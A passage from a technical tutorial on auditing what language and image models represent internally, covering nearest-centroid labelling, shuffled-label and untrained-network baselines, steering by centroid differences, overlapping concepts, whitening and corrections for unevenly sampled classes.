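The auditor also needs to know what score the procedure would give if the representations contained nothing of interest. The simplest way to estimate this is to shuffle the reference labels and repeat the whole procedure, including computing the centroids. If the score stays high, there is a leak or a mistake in the code. Rana shuffled answers between facts of the same kind and kept all wordings of a fact together, since separating them would have made the control too easy to beat. With the answers shuffled, the labels were right 6–8% of the time.

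A text-only baseline tests whether the label is already obvious from the input, since a town's name, for instance, can suggest its country. Rana described each question by its sequences of two to four characters, without a language model, and got 11–18%. In Llama-3.1-8B, the 32% just before the jump was already well above both floors. But character sequences don't capture what words mean, so this baseline can't rule out that the labels follow the question's topic. An auditor could add a stronger baseline that uses whole words. *Beyond Decodability* describes why this matters for grammatical categories, where a probe may appear to find the category when it has only identified the word.

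An untrained network has the same architecture as the model but random weights. Although it has learned nothing, its representations still carry traces of which words it received, and its scores can be high. *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for tools that split representations into interpretable features, reports 94% accuracy for probes on a trained language model and 84% on a randomly initialised one. Measured from a 50% baseline, most of the trained model's apparent success would be possible without training. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) found that automatic scores for how interpretable a model's features are can also be similar for trained and random networks. An auditor who invents a new score should therefore also compute it on an untrained network.

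Control tasks are a well-known precursor to shuffled labels. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, worried that a probe could score well by learning the task itself. They studied ELMo, an early language model, with probes that assigned each word one of 45 grammatical tags. For the control task, they gave each distinct word a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word occurred, so a probe could only succeed by memorising words. They defined selectivity as a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

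| Representation | Probe | Accuracy on real tags | Accuracy on random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo, first layer | Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo, first layer | Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| ELMo, second layer | Linear | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |
| Untrained layer on ELMo's word vectors | Linear | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |

The neural network predicted random tags almost as well as real ones, so its 97.3% accuracy is little evidence about the representation. The last two rows matter more for audits. The second layer is barely more accurate than an untrained one, but the probe on the untrained layer was much better at memorising words, which suggests that it relied on them more. When an untrained layer scores this high, an auditor who compares only accuracy could therefore miss what the second layer has learned about grammar.

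The nearest-centroid rule leaves less room for memorising because it stores only one average per concept. In Hewitt and Liang's setting, memorising also works only for words that occur in both the training and test sets. Splitting the data by subject removes most of this problem.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises selectivity on the grounds that random tags don't resemble language. A word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task always gives it the same tag, so the best strategy is to memorise the tags. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), the method that the paper's other experiments showed to be the most selective still reached 74.5% accuracy on random tags, which would make it the least selective by Hewitt and Liang's measure. The difference between accuracy on real tags and accuracy on random tags is therefore a rough guide, and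 the auditor should report both accuracies.

A more basic limit is that shuffling breaks every link between label and input, including the misleading ones. If most sentences about Argentina mention football, "Argentina" labels that actually follow football will still easily beat shuffled labels. A representation could therefore show high selectivity for a property while encoding a correlated one instead. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the insides of models, goes too far in taking high selectivity as a sign that the representation genuinely encodes the property.

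If the auditor suspects that a probe is detecting some other feature that correlates with the labels, a better control is to shuffle labels only among examples with the same value of that feature. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which internal states from a model's written reasoning would lead to a correct answer when copied into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could have done well by detecting position alone. To control for this, the researchers shuffled labels only among states at the same position. The real probes beat this control by an average AUC of 0.28 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 in Qwen 2.5 7B. In the football case, an auditor would shuffle the country labels separately among sentences that mention football and those that don't.

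### Re-estimating the centroids

Labels that pass these checks may still depend on which examples were used to compute the centroids. To test this, the auditor can resample the training subjects with replacement, recompute the whitening and the centroids, and relabel the same held-out examples. Repeating this a few hundred times shows how often each label changes. Rana resampled the test subjects 300 times but kept the centroids fixed, so the reported intervals leave out this source of uncertainty.

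In *Capsule Lens*, Tang, Saini and colleagues (2026) measured how much centroids vary between samples. For 796 visual concepts in four image and image-language models, they took two separate samples of each concept and compared the mean directions. With 5 examples per sample, the average difference corresponded to an angle of about 28 degrees. It fell to about 10 degrees with 50 examples and 7 degrees with 100. With 25 examples, the average cosine distance was 0.011 in one image encoder and 0.074 in another, so a sample size that works for one model may be too small for another.

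Whether 7 degrees is a small error depends on the angles between different concepts. If all representations share a large common component and the auditor hasn't centred them, the centroids of two countries might be only a few degrees apart. The number of changed labels is therefore a better measure of stability than how far the centroids move.

### Whether a concept has a region of its own

The nearest-centroid rule compares concepts with each other. Tang and colleagues instead test whether a single concept fills a region that excludes other inputs. They fit a "capsule" to 50 examples of a concept. The capsule contains every point whose angle to the examples' mean direction is no larger than the largest angle among the examples, and whose length is between the shortest and longest example lengths. *Coverage* is the share of new examples of the concept that fall inside the capsule. *Disentanglement*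 is measured on equal numbers of examples and non-examples, and is the share of points inside the capsule that belong to the concept, so 0.5 means no separation.

Average coverage was 0.943, which is about what any collection of inputs would give, including sentences picked at random. A fresh example has about a 1 in 51 chance of lying at a wider angle than all 50 fitted examples, the same chance of being shorter than all of them, and the same chance of being longer. About 3 in 51 fresh examples should therefore fall outside, which gives a coverage of 0.941. With 100 fitted examples, the same calculation predicts 0.970, and Tang and colleagues measured 0.971. Coverage is still useful for catching a mismatch between the examples an auditor fitted and those tested later, but a high value isn't evidence of a concept.

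Disentanglement is more informative. For visual concepts, it averaged between 0.50 and 0.55 across the parts of the models. In the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B, it was 0.79 for concepts defined by particular words and 0.57 for human-annotated categories of meaning. Tightening the boundaries helped only somewhat. When Tang and colleagues cut them to the central 80% of the fitted angles and lengths, disentanglement for visual concepts rose by 0.06, but coverage fell by about a third.

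These low values are a reason to be careful about what a label means. If the region for "dog" also contains many other inputs, the label "dog" doesn't show that there is a dog in the picture. Nearest-centroid labels may still work, because a point inside many capsules can be clearly closest to one centroid, and because the capsules' edges depend on the most unusual examples.

### New wordings and contexts

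Held-out examples usually come from the same source as the training examples and share its incidental features. The next check therefore applies the centroids to material that differs in everything except the concept. Rana tested them on questions reworded by a language model, keeping only rewordings that named the subject exactly and mentioned none of the possible answers. Rana also built centroids from one type of question and tested them on another. Country centroids built from questions about people's citizenship identified the same countries in questions about towns and films, which rules out the possibility that the centroids represent only a type of question.

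The model's own answer carried over, and, as noted earlier, centroids built from the correct answers fitted less well. An auditor who uses correct answers as reference labels should therefore score the questions the model answered correctly separately from those it got wrong. Otherwise, a model that places a Chilean town in Argentina will appear to have a confused representation of the two countries, when it may only have one fact wrong.

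Work on images shows the risk of skipping this check most clearly. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained probes without any examples of the concept they were supposed to detect. For "horse", they first trained an ordinary probe on the representations of ResNet50, an image classifier, and collected 50 pictures without horses that the probe misclassified as horses. They then trained a new probe to tell these pictures from other pictures without horses. Over 148 concepts, such probes detected the real objects with an average accuracy of 74%, against 81% for ordinary probes and 50% for guessing. The new horse probe had presumably learned to detect pasture instead of horses. The ordinary probes seem to have relied on similar cues, since their directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.62 with those of the new probes.

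High accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether a direction matches its concept. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues next replaced the backgrounds in the test pictures with random ones. Accuracy fell from 80% to 54% for the difference in means, which is equivalent to the nearest-centroid rule for two concepts, and from 83% to 55% for trained probes. More training examples improved the trained probes but not the difference in means. If 99 of 100 horses stand on grass, one horse on a beach hardly changes the average, but a trained probe can adjust its boundary to fit it.

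Some of the drop may come from the altered pictures, because the network wasn't trained on objects against random backgrounds. The directions also captured more than the background. Moving a representation along the direction for "dog" raised the network's scores for dog breeds about 70% of the time, compared with about half the time for an irrelevant direction. Still, a rule whose accuracy falls almost to chance when the background changes isn't a reliable detector of the object.

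In text, the auditor can write examples that break the likely associations, such as sentences about Argentina's tax law or about causation without the word "because". The examples also need to vary in format, since *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) points to accurate probes that exploited the format of a task. Averaging alone doesn't remove an association that is common in the examples, so the auditor should also use the varied examples to compute the centroids.

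### Moving a representation to another centroid

Labels can pass all of these checks and still describe something that has no effect on the model's output. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) examined cases in which a model chose the wrong answer from a set of candidates. In one task, a linear probe on the last layer recovered the right answer in 74% of these cases, compared with about 2% for guessing. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects. In the final layer, probes could read the count from the representations of the objects, but replacing these representations no longer affected the answer. In middle layers, replacing them changed the answer even though probes could read little from them.

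One weak test of the labels' relevance requires no intervention on the model. Rana took questions the model had answered wrongly and checked whether it picked the right option when the same question was multiple choice. When it did, the correct answer's centroid was typically the nearest or second nearest to the original representation. When it didn't, that centroid typically ranked between fourth and eighth. The centroid ranking predicted whether the model would pick the right option with an AUC of 0.75 to 0.82, much better than the model's confidence in its reply (0.49 to 0.66) but no better than the ranking of answers in its final output (0.77 to 0.82).

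The stronger test changes the representation and observes the reply. For a question the model had answered wrongly, Rana added the difference between two centroids to the representation at the last token of the prompt:

$$z' = z + (\mu_{\text{right}} - \mu_{\text{given}}).$$

The model then generated its reply without further changes. When the representation was moved late in the network, the model gave the right answer in 83–97% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 2–4% for random moves of the same length. This is strong evidence that the later layers respond to where a representation lies relative to the centroids.

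The result from before the jump is the most useful for auditors. In Llama-3.1-8B, labels at the layer just before it were right 32% of the time, compared with at most 18% for spelling and 8% for shuffled labels. By the usual standards of probing, that layer represents the answer. Yet moving representations between centroids before the jump almost never produced the right answer. One possible reason is that early centroids lie closer together, making the moves too short to matter. To test this, Rana rescaled the moves in Llama-3.2-1B to a fixed share of the typical representation length at each layer, using 224 wrong answers. Early moves still almost never worked. An auditor who had only compared the labels with the spelling and shuffled-label baselines would have named a concept at a layer where changing it makes almost no difference.

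It is less clear why the early moves fail. The early labels may reflect loose associations that later layers ignore, or the model may use the concept elsewhere. Rana cites earlier work showing that when a language model recalls a fact, information about the subject travels through the layers to the last token. If the country is still stored at the tokens of the person's name, it could override a change at the last token when it arrives there. Distinguishing these explanations would require moving the representations of the name as well. A failed move therefore shows that the model doesn't use the concept at that layer and position, but the concept could still matter elsewhere.

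Successful moves are similarly ambiguous. The difference between two centroids contains everything that differs on average between the two groups of questions, so something correlated with the country could cause part of the effect. Transfer between types of question makes this less likely. A harder problem is that every question in the study ends with the model naming the answer. A representation near the centroid for Argentina could encode the country or prepare the model to say "Argentina". Rana found that the labels don't depend on the directions the model uses to output the answer words, which suggests that they reflect more than the next word. But the tests can't fully separate the two explanations, so the same centroids may not identify a passage about Argentina in which the model has no reason to name the country.

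The study also doesn't show how far the pattern extends. Sports had a much smaller jump than the other kinds of answer. They were the only answers that weren't names, but there were also at most ten of them, all from one type of question, so Rana couldn't tell which difference explained the smaller jump. Concepts such as "sentence about causation" are even less like country names than sports are, so an auditor who uses them would have to run all the checks again.

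## When concepts overlap

An auditor may find that the nearest-centroid rule labels many sentences about causation as sentences about order in time. The concepts may be vague or nested, so that people would give some sentences either label. The model may represent both kinds of sentence alike. Or it may represent them differently, but in a way that comparing averages misses. Each explanation needs a different remedy. To tell them apart, the auditor can check whether a second annotator also confuses the two concepts and whether a trained probe can separate them at the same layer.

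| Source of the overlap | Second annotator | Trained probe, same layer | What helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague or nested concept | Disagrees, or accepts both labels | Fails on the disputed examples | Clearer definitions, separate yes/no labels |
| Mixed representation | Agrees with the first | Fails | Abstaining, or reporting the confusion as a finding |
| Nearest-centroid rule | Agrees with the first | Succeeds | Whitening, several centroids, nearest neighbours |

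A mixed representation is the hardest of these causes to establish, because the evidence for it is a failed probe, and one trained on more examples or with a curved boundary might still succeed. The causes can also occur together, so correcting the labels may reveal a second problem.

### Vague and nested concepts

Mistakes in the reference labels can lower the measured score a great deal without making the rule any worse. Suppose two concepts are equally common and annotators swap 20% of the labels at random. Each centroid then moves a fifth of the way towards the other:

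$$\mu_1' = 0.8\,\mu_1 + 0.2\,\mu_2, \qquad \mu_2' = 0.8\,\mu_2 + 0.2\,\mu_1 .$$

The boundary halfway between the two centroids does not move, so with enough examples the rule gives the same labels as before. If 98% of those labels are right but only 80% of the reference labels are, the two sets match in only $0.8 \times 0.98 + 0.2 \times 0.02$, or 79%, of cases. Correcting the reference labels would raise the score by 19 points with no change to the model.

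Annotators usually disagree about particular kinds of sentences, such as "the road was icy and the car skidded", which implies a cause without stating one. The auditor should therefore score disputed sentences separately from those on which annotators agree. If the rule does badly only on the disputed sentences, the definition of the concept needs revising.

When one concept is nested inside another, confusion runs mostly in one direction. Every dog is an animal, but the rule can return only one label. The "animal" centroid averages over all the kinds of animal in the examples, so a picture of a dog usually lies closer to the "dog" centroid. The confusion matrix therefore shows many "animal" examples labelled "dog" but few "dog" examples labelled "animal". If a tenth of the examples with the reference label "animal" show dogs and the rule labels them all "dog", recall for "animal" can't exceed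 90%, even though each of those labels is true.

A label that is right for a whole example can also be wrong for parts of it. *The SuperActivator Mechanism* (Goldberg, Stein and colleagues, 2025) studies the representations of single tokens, which in an image are small patches. It counts a token as an example of "joy" if annotators marked the surrounding passage as joyful, even if the token is a word like "the". It scores each token by its dot product with a concept vector. In OpenSurfaces, a collection of annotated images, only about 40% of the tokens inside a concept's region scored above the 98th percentile of tokens from images without the concept, even at the best layer. The concept vectors came from trained linear classifiers, so the nearest-centroid rule can't explain the low scores. Some of the low-scoring tokens may be mislabeled, or the model may not encode the concept in every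 token.

The concept was still detectable in the image or text as a whole. Goldberg and colleagues compared several ways of combining the tokens, using F1, a score that penalizes both missed concepts and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. In Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct, using only the highest-scoring tokens gave an F1 of 0.83 on COCO, a set of everyday photographs, while averaging over all tokens gave 0.67. On GoEmotions, a set of texts labelled for emotion, the scores were 0.45 and 0.28. Adding tokens beyond the top 5–10% of the concept's own scores made detection worse. An auditor who averages over tokens and finds that two concepts overlap should therefore repeat the test with only the highest-scoring tokens.

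Goldberg and colleagues attribute the pattern to attention, which copies information between tokens in a model. They prove that an attention component that both reads and writes a concept can widen the gaps between tokens that already score high faster than the gaps between the rest. With enough layers, the effect levels off. Disabling such components in real models shrank the gaps more than disabling random ones.

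They also report that most images containing a concept had at least one token scoring above the 98th percentile of tokens from images without it. This is weak evidence by itself. If each image had 100 independent tokens, about 87% of images without the concept would also have at least one token above that threshold. A rule based on the highest-scoring token needs a much stricter threshold, and the auditor should set it using whole images rather than individual tokens.

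### How far apart the centroids must be

When the reference labels are sound, accuracy depends on the distance between the centroids relative to the spread of the examples. Take two equally frequent concepts whose examples have the same round normal spread, and let $\Delta$ be the distance between their centroids in standard deviations. The boundary lies $\Delta/2$ from each centroid. An example gets the wrong label only if it strays more than $\Delta/2$ towards the other concept, and its position in all other directions makes no difference. Accuracy is therefore

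$$\text{accuracy} = \Phi(\Delta/2),$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$. This gives 69% for centroids 1 standard deviation apart, 84% for 2 and 98% for 4. Since no rule does better under these conditions, the remaining errors come from the representation itself.

Accuracy falls as the number of concepts grows, because each example has more wrong centroids it could be closest to. If every pair of concepts is 4 standard deviations apart, accuracy drops from 98% with two concepts to about 88% with ten. An audit of 50 countries can therefore have many errors even if every pair of countries is well separated.

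The standard deviation in $\Delta$ is the spread along the line between the centroids. Some measures of separation use the total spread instead, which can make distinct concepts appear to overlap. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (Henry, 2026), a study of how concept directions change from layer to layer in language models, divides the distance between centroids by the square root of the variance summed over all dimensions. If the spread is the same in every direction, this score equals $\Delta/\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions. In 2,048 dimensions, concepts that the rule separates with 98% accuracy would then score only 0.09. The score can be useful for comparing layers of one model, which is how Henry uses it, but a low score doesn't show that concepts overlap.

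Centroids can also lie close together while their examples stay apart. Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026), in *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, found this in Stable Diffusion v1.4, a model that generates images from text. They put the name of each concept into the same 50 prompt templates and recorded the model's representation halfway through generating each image. For each target concept, they chose as neighbours the related concepts with the closest centroids. They measured overlap as the share of the target's examples that had at least one example from a neighbour within the median distance between the target's own examples.

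"Castle" had six neighbours, including "fortress" and "palace", but an overlap of only 0.27. "Horse" had seven neighbours and an overlap of 0.81, and "dog" had five and an overlap of 0.89. An auditor who looked only at which centroids were close would have expected "castle" to overlap with its neighbours about as much as "horse" does.

Much of the overlap among animals is between a concept and a more specific one that it includes. The neighbours of "dog", for example, were "puppy" and four breeds of dog. For "horse", Wang and colleagues also report the share of its examples that each neighbour came close to: 78% for "mare", 41% for "donkey" and 30% for "zebra". Because a mare is a horse, only figures like those for "donkey" and "zebra" could show that the model places different things together.

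A classifier might still tell horses from donkeys despite these figures. Consider two round clusters in 128 dimensions with centroids 4 standard deviations apart. Two examples of the same concept are typically 16 standard deviations apart, and two examples of different concepts 16.5. Among 50 examples of the other concept, at least one will almost always fall within the radius by chance. The overlap measured with straight-line distance would therefore be close to 1, even though the nearest-centroid rule would be right 98% of the time. The same problem can arise with the cosine distance that Wang and colleagues used. A low overlap is good evidence that concepts are separate, but if the overlap is high, the auditor should train a probe.

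Overlap also depends on the layer and generation step where it is measured. Across six layers of the same model, the overlap for "castle" ranged from 0.00 to 0.39. At step 10 of 50 in generating the image, it was 0.77.

Wang and colleagues developed the measure to predict the side effects of making a model forget a concept. They tested 13 methods of doing so. For STEREO, one of the most thorough, they scored how well the edited model could still draw the neighbours, with the original model's score set at 100. The score was 32 for the neighbours of "castle" and 1.8 for those of "dog". Nesting inflates this contrast, because a model that can no longer draw dogs should also fail to draw labradors. When "castle" and the four original animals are left out, the effect is small, though its direction fits their theory. Across five further concepts with overlaps from 0.37 to 0.83, the average score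 for four methods fell from 65.0 to 58.8.

### Overlap that only the rule creates

The formula $\Phi(\Delta/2)$ assumes a round spread, and the rule can do much worse when the spread is stretched. Suppose two equally frequent concepts have centroids at (1, 1) and (−1, −1). Within each concept, examples have a standard deviation of 4 along the first axis and 0.5 along the second. The centroids differ by the same amount on both axes, so the nearest-centroid rule weights both axes equally and assigns an example to the first concept if the sum of its coordinates is positive. For the first concept, this sum has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{4^2+0.5^2} = 4.03$, so the rule is right in $\Phi(2/4.03)$, or 69%, of cases.

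Linear discriminant analysis, which is the centroid rule after whitening by the within-class covariance, divides the difference on each axis by the variance there. It gives the second axis 64 times the weight of the first. The distance between the centroids becomes

$$\Delta = \sqrt{\frac{2^2}{4^2}+\frac{2^2}{0.5^2}} = 4.03,$$

and accuracy rises to $\Phi(4.03/2)$, or 98%. The representations are the same in both cases. An auditor who used only raw distances would report a serious confusion between two concepts that the model separates almost perfectly.

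In an extreme case, two concepts have the same centroid. Suppose a model arranges sentences about weather along a line from cold to hot. Sentences about extreme temperatures form one cluster at −2 and another at +2, while sentences about mild weather form a cluster at 0. Both concepts then have their centroid at 0, so the nearest-centroid rule can't distinguish them. If each cluster has a standard deviation of 0.5 and the two concepts are equally frequent, labeling every point more than 1 unit from 0 "extreme" and the rest "mild" would be right about 97% of the time. Whitening can't help, because identical centroids stay identical after rescaling. A linear probe trained in the usual way would do no better, because the class means are equal.

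Henry provides the best evidence that centroids miss concepts in real language models. For each of 17 concepts, including causation, authorization and sarcasm, Henry used 250 pairs of sentences written by language models, one expressing the concept and one meant not to. In six models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, Henry used three methods to learn a direction from 400 of the sentences and rank the other 100, keeping both sentences of each pair on the same side of the split. The average AUC was 0.965 for the difference in means, 0.998 for logistic regression and 0.997 for linear discriminant analysis. If the scores had equal normal spreads, an AUC of 0.965 would correspond to an accuracy of about 90%, and 0.998 to about 98%.

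The gap was uneven across the 102 combinations of model and concept. In 54 of them, the difference in means already reached 0.99, and logistic regression added only 0.002. In the 22 where the difference in means fell below 0.95, logistic regression added 0.119. These failures were concentrated in causation, authorization, threat severity and deception. For the first three, logistic regression scored at or above its own average, so the models did separate the sentences, but the centroids did not capture the separation.

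Henry cautions that the probes had only 400 training examples in 2,048 to 2,560 dimensions. With so many dimensions, a linear probe can fit almost any labelling of its training sentences, so a perfect fit isn't evidence that it detects the concept. The reported scores are more credible because they come from new pairs, but language models wrote these pairs too, so a probe might have learned a pattern in how those models write about a concept. The study also measures only how well a direction ranks sentences. Nearest-centroid labels depend on a threshold as well, so they could do worse than the AUC suggests.

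Human raters checked 180 of the pairs, about ten per concept. They found only about 63% valid for causation and deception, because many of the contrasting sentences expressed the opposite of the concept instead of lacking it. A probe can separate opposites perfectly, so its success on these pairs doesn't show that the model distinguishes sentences with the concept from sentences without it. The raters found at least 76% of the pairs valid for 14 concepts, including authorization, which makes authorization a cleaner example of a concept that the centroids missed.

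Deception was also the only concept on which both methods did clearly worse than usual, with an AUC of 0.880 for the difference in means and 0.976 for logistic regression. Henry suspects bad labels, because a probe with more parameters than examples should otherwise have done well. But such a probe can also fail on new sentences because it was trained on too few. It would take more pairs and a second round of annotation to tell which explanation is right.

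Too few examples can also create overlap by making the centroids unreliable. Henry split the pairs of each concept in half and computed the difference in means from each half. In seven models, the two directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.97. In Gemma-2-2b, it was 0.76, even though probes could still recover the concepts from held-out sentences. Removing the centroid direction from that model's representations left the probes' average AUC at about 0.95, while the same operation in GPT-2 cut it from 0.995 to 0.64. Henry extrapolates that Gemma-2-2b would need roughly 15 times as many pairs as GPT-2 for equally stable directions. The split-half comparison takes little compute and is worth running before any audit.

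Reusing centroids at a different layer can also create overlap. Across 29 models, the difference-in-means directions at the start and end of the layers where a concept took shape had an average cosine similarity of only 0.285. Some of this change in direction is noise, since early estimates are less reliable, but the auditor should still compute new centroids at each layer.

### Choosing a remedy

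The stretched and coinciding examples show that no single replacement for the rule suits every case. The table gives the accuracy of four methods on both, assuming unlimited examples and equally frequent concepts. The third method uses k-means clustering to split each concept's examples into two groups, each with its own centroid.

| Method | Stretched spread | Coinciding centroids |
|---|---|---|
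| Nearest centroid | 69% | 50% |
| Nearest centroid after within-class whitening | 98% | 50% |
| Two centroids per concept | 73% | 96% |
| Single nearest neighbour | 97% | 95% |

Whitening is the first thing to try because it keeps one centroid per concept, so it still tests how the model arranges its concepts. In Henry's comparison, it closed nearly all of the gap to logistic regression. Its main drawback is that the auditor has to estimate the within-class covariance matrix. With 400 examples in 2,048 dimensions, the estimated matrix has no inverse, so the auditor must first reduce the number of dimensions or pull the estimated variances towards their average. Whitening also amplifies noise in directions unrelated to the concept.

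Several centroids per concept help when a concept has distinct subtypes. An example takes the concept label of its closest centroid, whichever subtype that centroid represents. The auditor can choose the number of centroids by accuracy on one set of held-out examples and report accuracy on another. Each additional centroid leaves fewer examples for the others. If 60 examples are split among three centroids, each centroid is the mean of about 20, and its expected squared error is about three times that of a single centroid for the same spread. The auditor should also read the examples in each group. If "extreme temperature" splits into heatwaves and cold spells, the split shows something about how the model organises the concept, and two separate labels may describe the model better than one.

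At the extreme, every example is its own centroid, which is nearest-neighbour labelling. It can follow boundaries of any shape, but it averages out less noise. For two round concepts 2 standard deviations apart, a single nearest neighbour is right only 78% of the time even with unlimited examples, compared with 84% for the centroid rule. Voting among more neighbours narrows this gap. Variation unrelated to the concept also causes errors, which is why the method did poorly on the personas Sun and colleagues tested. Because a single stored example can decide a label, near copies of the test examples inflate its score more than they inflate the centroid rule's score.

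More flexible methods don't always help with small samples. Vera compared centroids, nearest neighbours and logistic regression on the same image representations, using three labels with five examples of each.

| Examples that share a label | Centroid | Nearest neighbours | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| One category | 0.943 | 0.932 | 0.949 |
| Two similar categories | 0.847 | 0.833 | 0.843 |
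| Two very different categories | 0.530 | 0.529 | 0.535 |

Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.333. Nearest neighbours should in principle cope with a label that covers both frogs and trucks, but five examples leave only two or three for each category, which probably isn't enough. The competing labels matter too. In Vera's later experiment, only one of the three labels joined two categories, and average accuracy stayed at about 0.82 even when those two categories were far apart. Stored examples had a clear advantage in the reverse task, picking an image that matches a given label, probably because the image closest to the average of several subtypes can belong to none of them.

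None of these methods handles nested concepts, because each still returns a single label. The auditor needs a separate yes/no rule for each concept, so that a picture can be both "dog" and "animal", or neither. A simple rule compares an example's distance to the concept's centroid with its distance to the centroid of everything else, but the result still depends on which examples the auditor includes in "everything else". False positives also accumulate across concepts. With 50 concepts and a false-positive rate of 5% for each, an input that belongs to none of them gets 2.5 wrong labels on average. Nor does a yes/no rule solve the problem of coinciding centroids. In the weather example, members of "extreme temperature" lie further from their own centroid than non-members do, so a rule that accepts points near the centroid would accept non-members and reject members.

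Abstaining is appropriate when the representation mixes the concepts. For two round concepts 2 standard deviations apart, not labelling examples within 0.9 standard deviations of the boundary raises accuracy on the rest from 84% to 95%. This excludes 43% of the examples, but no other rule could have labelled them reliably. In the stretched example, abstaining is a poor substitute for whitening, because the auditor would have to leave about nine in ten examples unlabelled to reach even 90% accuracy with raw distances.

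On real text, a method that abstains can leave out more than half of the tokens. In *Beyond Linear Concepts*, Specht, Krey and colleagues (2026) looked for concepts in nine language models by finding dense clusters of tokens, of any shape, without centroids or reference labels. They left tokens in sparse regions unassigned. The median share of tokens in a cluster was 45%, and the share fell from about 65% in early layers to about 40% in later ones. An auditor who compares layers should therefore score them all on the tokens that got a label at every layer, though this reduces the sample further.

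## When classes are unevenly sampled

The rule can also confuse two concepts when the auditor has many examples of one and few of the other. A collection of news text might contain 1,000 sentences about Argentina and only 10 about Uruguay. Uruguay's centroid is then noisy, which makes it look too far from the sentences being labelled. If most of the sentences about Argentina concern football, Argentina's centroid sits too close to football. If the labels are later applied to text in which the two countries are equally common, the audit's accuracy figures no longer hold. The model's own training data may have been just as uneven, so its rare concepts may really lie close together. The auditor needs to know which of these has happened, because collecting more sentences of the same kind fixes only the noise.

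### Small classes look too far away

Let $\mu$ be the true mean of a concept and $\hat\mu$ the centroid computed from $n$ independent examples with covariance $\Sigma$. As noted earlier, the error $e = \hat\mu - \mu$ has an expected squared length of $\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)/n$. For a representation $z$ that is not one of those examples, the expected squared distance to the centroid is

$$E\|z-\hat\mu\|^2 = \|z-\mu\|^2 - 2\,(z-\mu)\cdot E[e] + E\|e\|^2 = \|z-\mu\|^2 + \frac{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)}{n}.$$

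The middle term vanishes because the error averages to zero. On average, each estimated centroid is therefore farther from $z$ than the true one, by an amount that does not depend on $z$. If all concepts have the same spread and the same number of examples, this excess cancels when the rule compares distances. If only the numbers differ, the rule is biased toward concepts with more examples.

The effect can be large. Suppose representations have 1,000 dimensions with a variance of 1 in each, and the true centroids of concepts A and B are 5 units apart. The auditor has 1,000 examples of A and 10 of B, so the excess is 1 for A and 100 for B. The table shows the average squared distances from a new example of B.

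| Distance from a B example to | True centroid | Estimated centroid | Estimated, minus the excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,025 | 1,026 | 1,025 |
| B | 1,000 | 1,100 | 1,000 |

With the true centroids, the rule would label 99% of examples correctly. With the estimated ones, the average B example is 74 units closer to A's centroid than to B's. This difference has a standard deviation of about 23, so fewer than one B example in a thousand gets the right label. If the test set has the same mix as the sample, overall accuracy is still 99%, but balanced accuracy is 50%. An auditor looking at the confusion matrix would see nearly every B example labelled A and might conclude that the model can't distinguish A from B.

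Subtracting the excess raises accuracy to about 86% for both concepts. Accuracy stays below the full 99% because the subtraction removes only the average effect of the error in B's centroid, which is still about 10 units from where it should be, twice the distance between the two concepts. With 100 examples of B, the corrected rule would be right 98% of the time, while the uncorrected rule would mislabel 9% of B's examples.

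Hall and Pham (2010), in *Optimal Properties of Centroid-Based Classifiers for Very High-Dimensional Data*, study this correction under the name of scale adjustment. In the notation used here, it replaces the squared distance to each centroid with

$$\|z-\hat\mu_c\|^2 - \frac{\hat\tau_c^2}{n_c}, \qquad \hat\tau_c^2 = \frac{1}{n_c-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n_c}\|z_i-\hat\mu_c\|^2 ,$$

where $\hat\tau_c^2$ estimates $\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)$ from the concept's own examples. It needs at least two examples of each concept. Because the spread is estimated separately for each concept, the correction also helps when the numbers are equal but one concept is broader. With 50 examples each, "animal" would probably have a larger excess than "poodle".

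Hall and Pham also give a condition for the uncorrected rule to work when there are far more dimensions than examples. The squared distance between the true centroids must be larger than the difference between the two excesses. In the example, the squared distance is 25 and the difference is 99. The auditor would need 39 examples of B to meet the condition, and even then the rule would mislabel about half of B's examples. The proofs assume that the dimensions aren't too strongly correlated, which is doubtful for raw representations dominated by a few directions. The excess doesn't depend on that assumption.

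Hall and Pham's test on real data is weak evidence about uneven samples, because they always drew the same number of examples from each class. It is better evidence that centroids can work with few examples. They classified suspicious regions in breast X-rays as malignant or benign from 117 measurements. With 15 to 20 examples per class, the corrected centroid rule was almost always the best of five methods on malignant regions, where each method was right 71–74% of the time.

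Blagus and Lusa (2010), in *Class prediction for high-dimensional class-imbalanced data*, simulated cases with 1,000 measurements each, 20 of which differed between two classes. They trained several kinds of classifier on the 40 measurements that seemed to differ most. When trained on 4 cases of one class and 76 of the other, the classifiers assigned every test case to the larger class. When the researchers kept only 4 cases of the larger class, accuracy was about 70% for both classes. Repeating this with different random draws and taking a majority vote raised accuracy to around 85% for most classifiers.

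The same pattern appeared in real data on gene activity in breast tumours. Classifiers trained on 20 tumours with oestrogen receptors and 5 without were right on more than 90% of new tumours with receptors but on only about 20–60% of those without. When they were trained on 5 of each, accuracy was about 75% for both.

Discarding examples works because it makes the two excesses equal, but it also makes the larger class's centroid noisier. In the example of A and B, cutting A to 10 examples would give about 79% accuracy, compared with 86% for the correction. An auditor can recover the difference by averaging the distances over many draws. Over all possible draws of 10 from the 1,000, the squared distance from an example to A's centroid averages about $1000 \times (1/10 - 1/1000) = 99$ more than the squared distance to the full centroid. The correction changes the comparison by the same amount,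 so the two methods give nearly the same labels.

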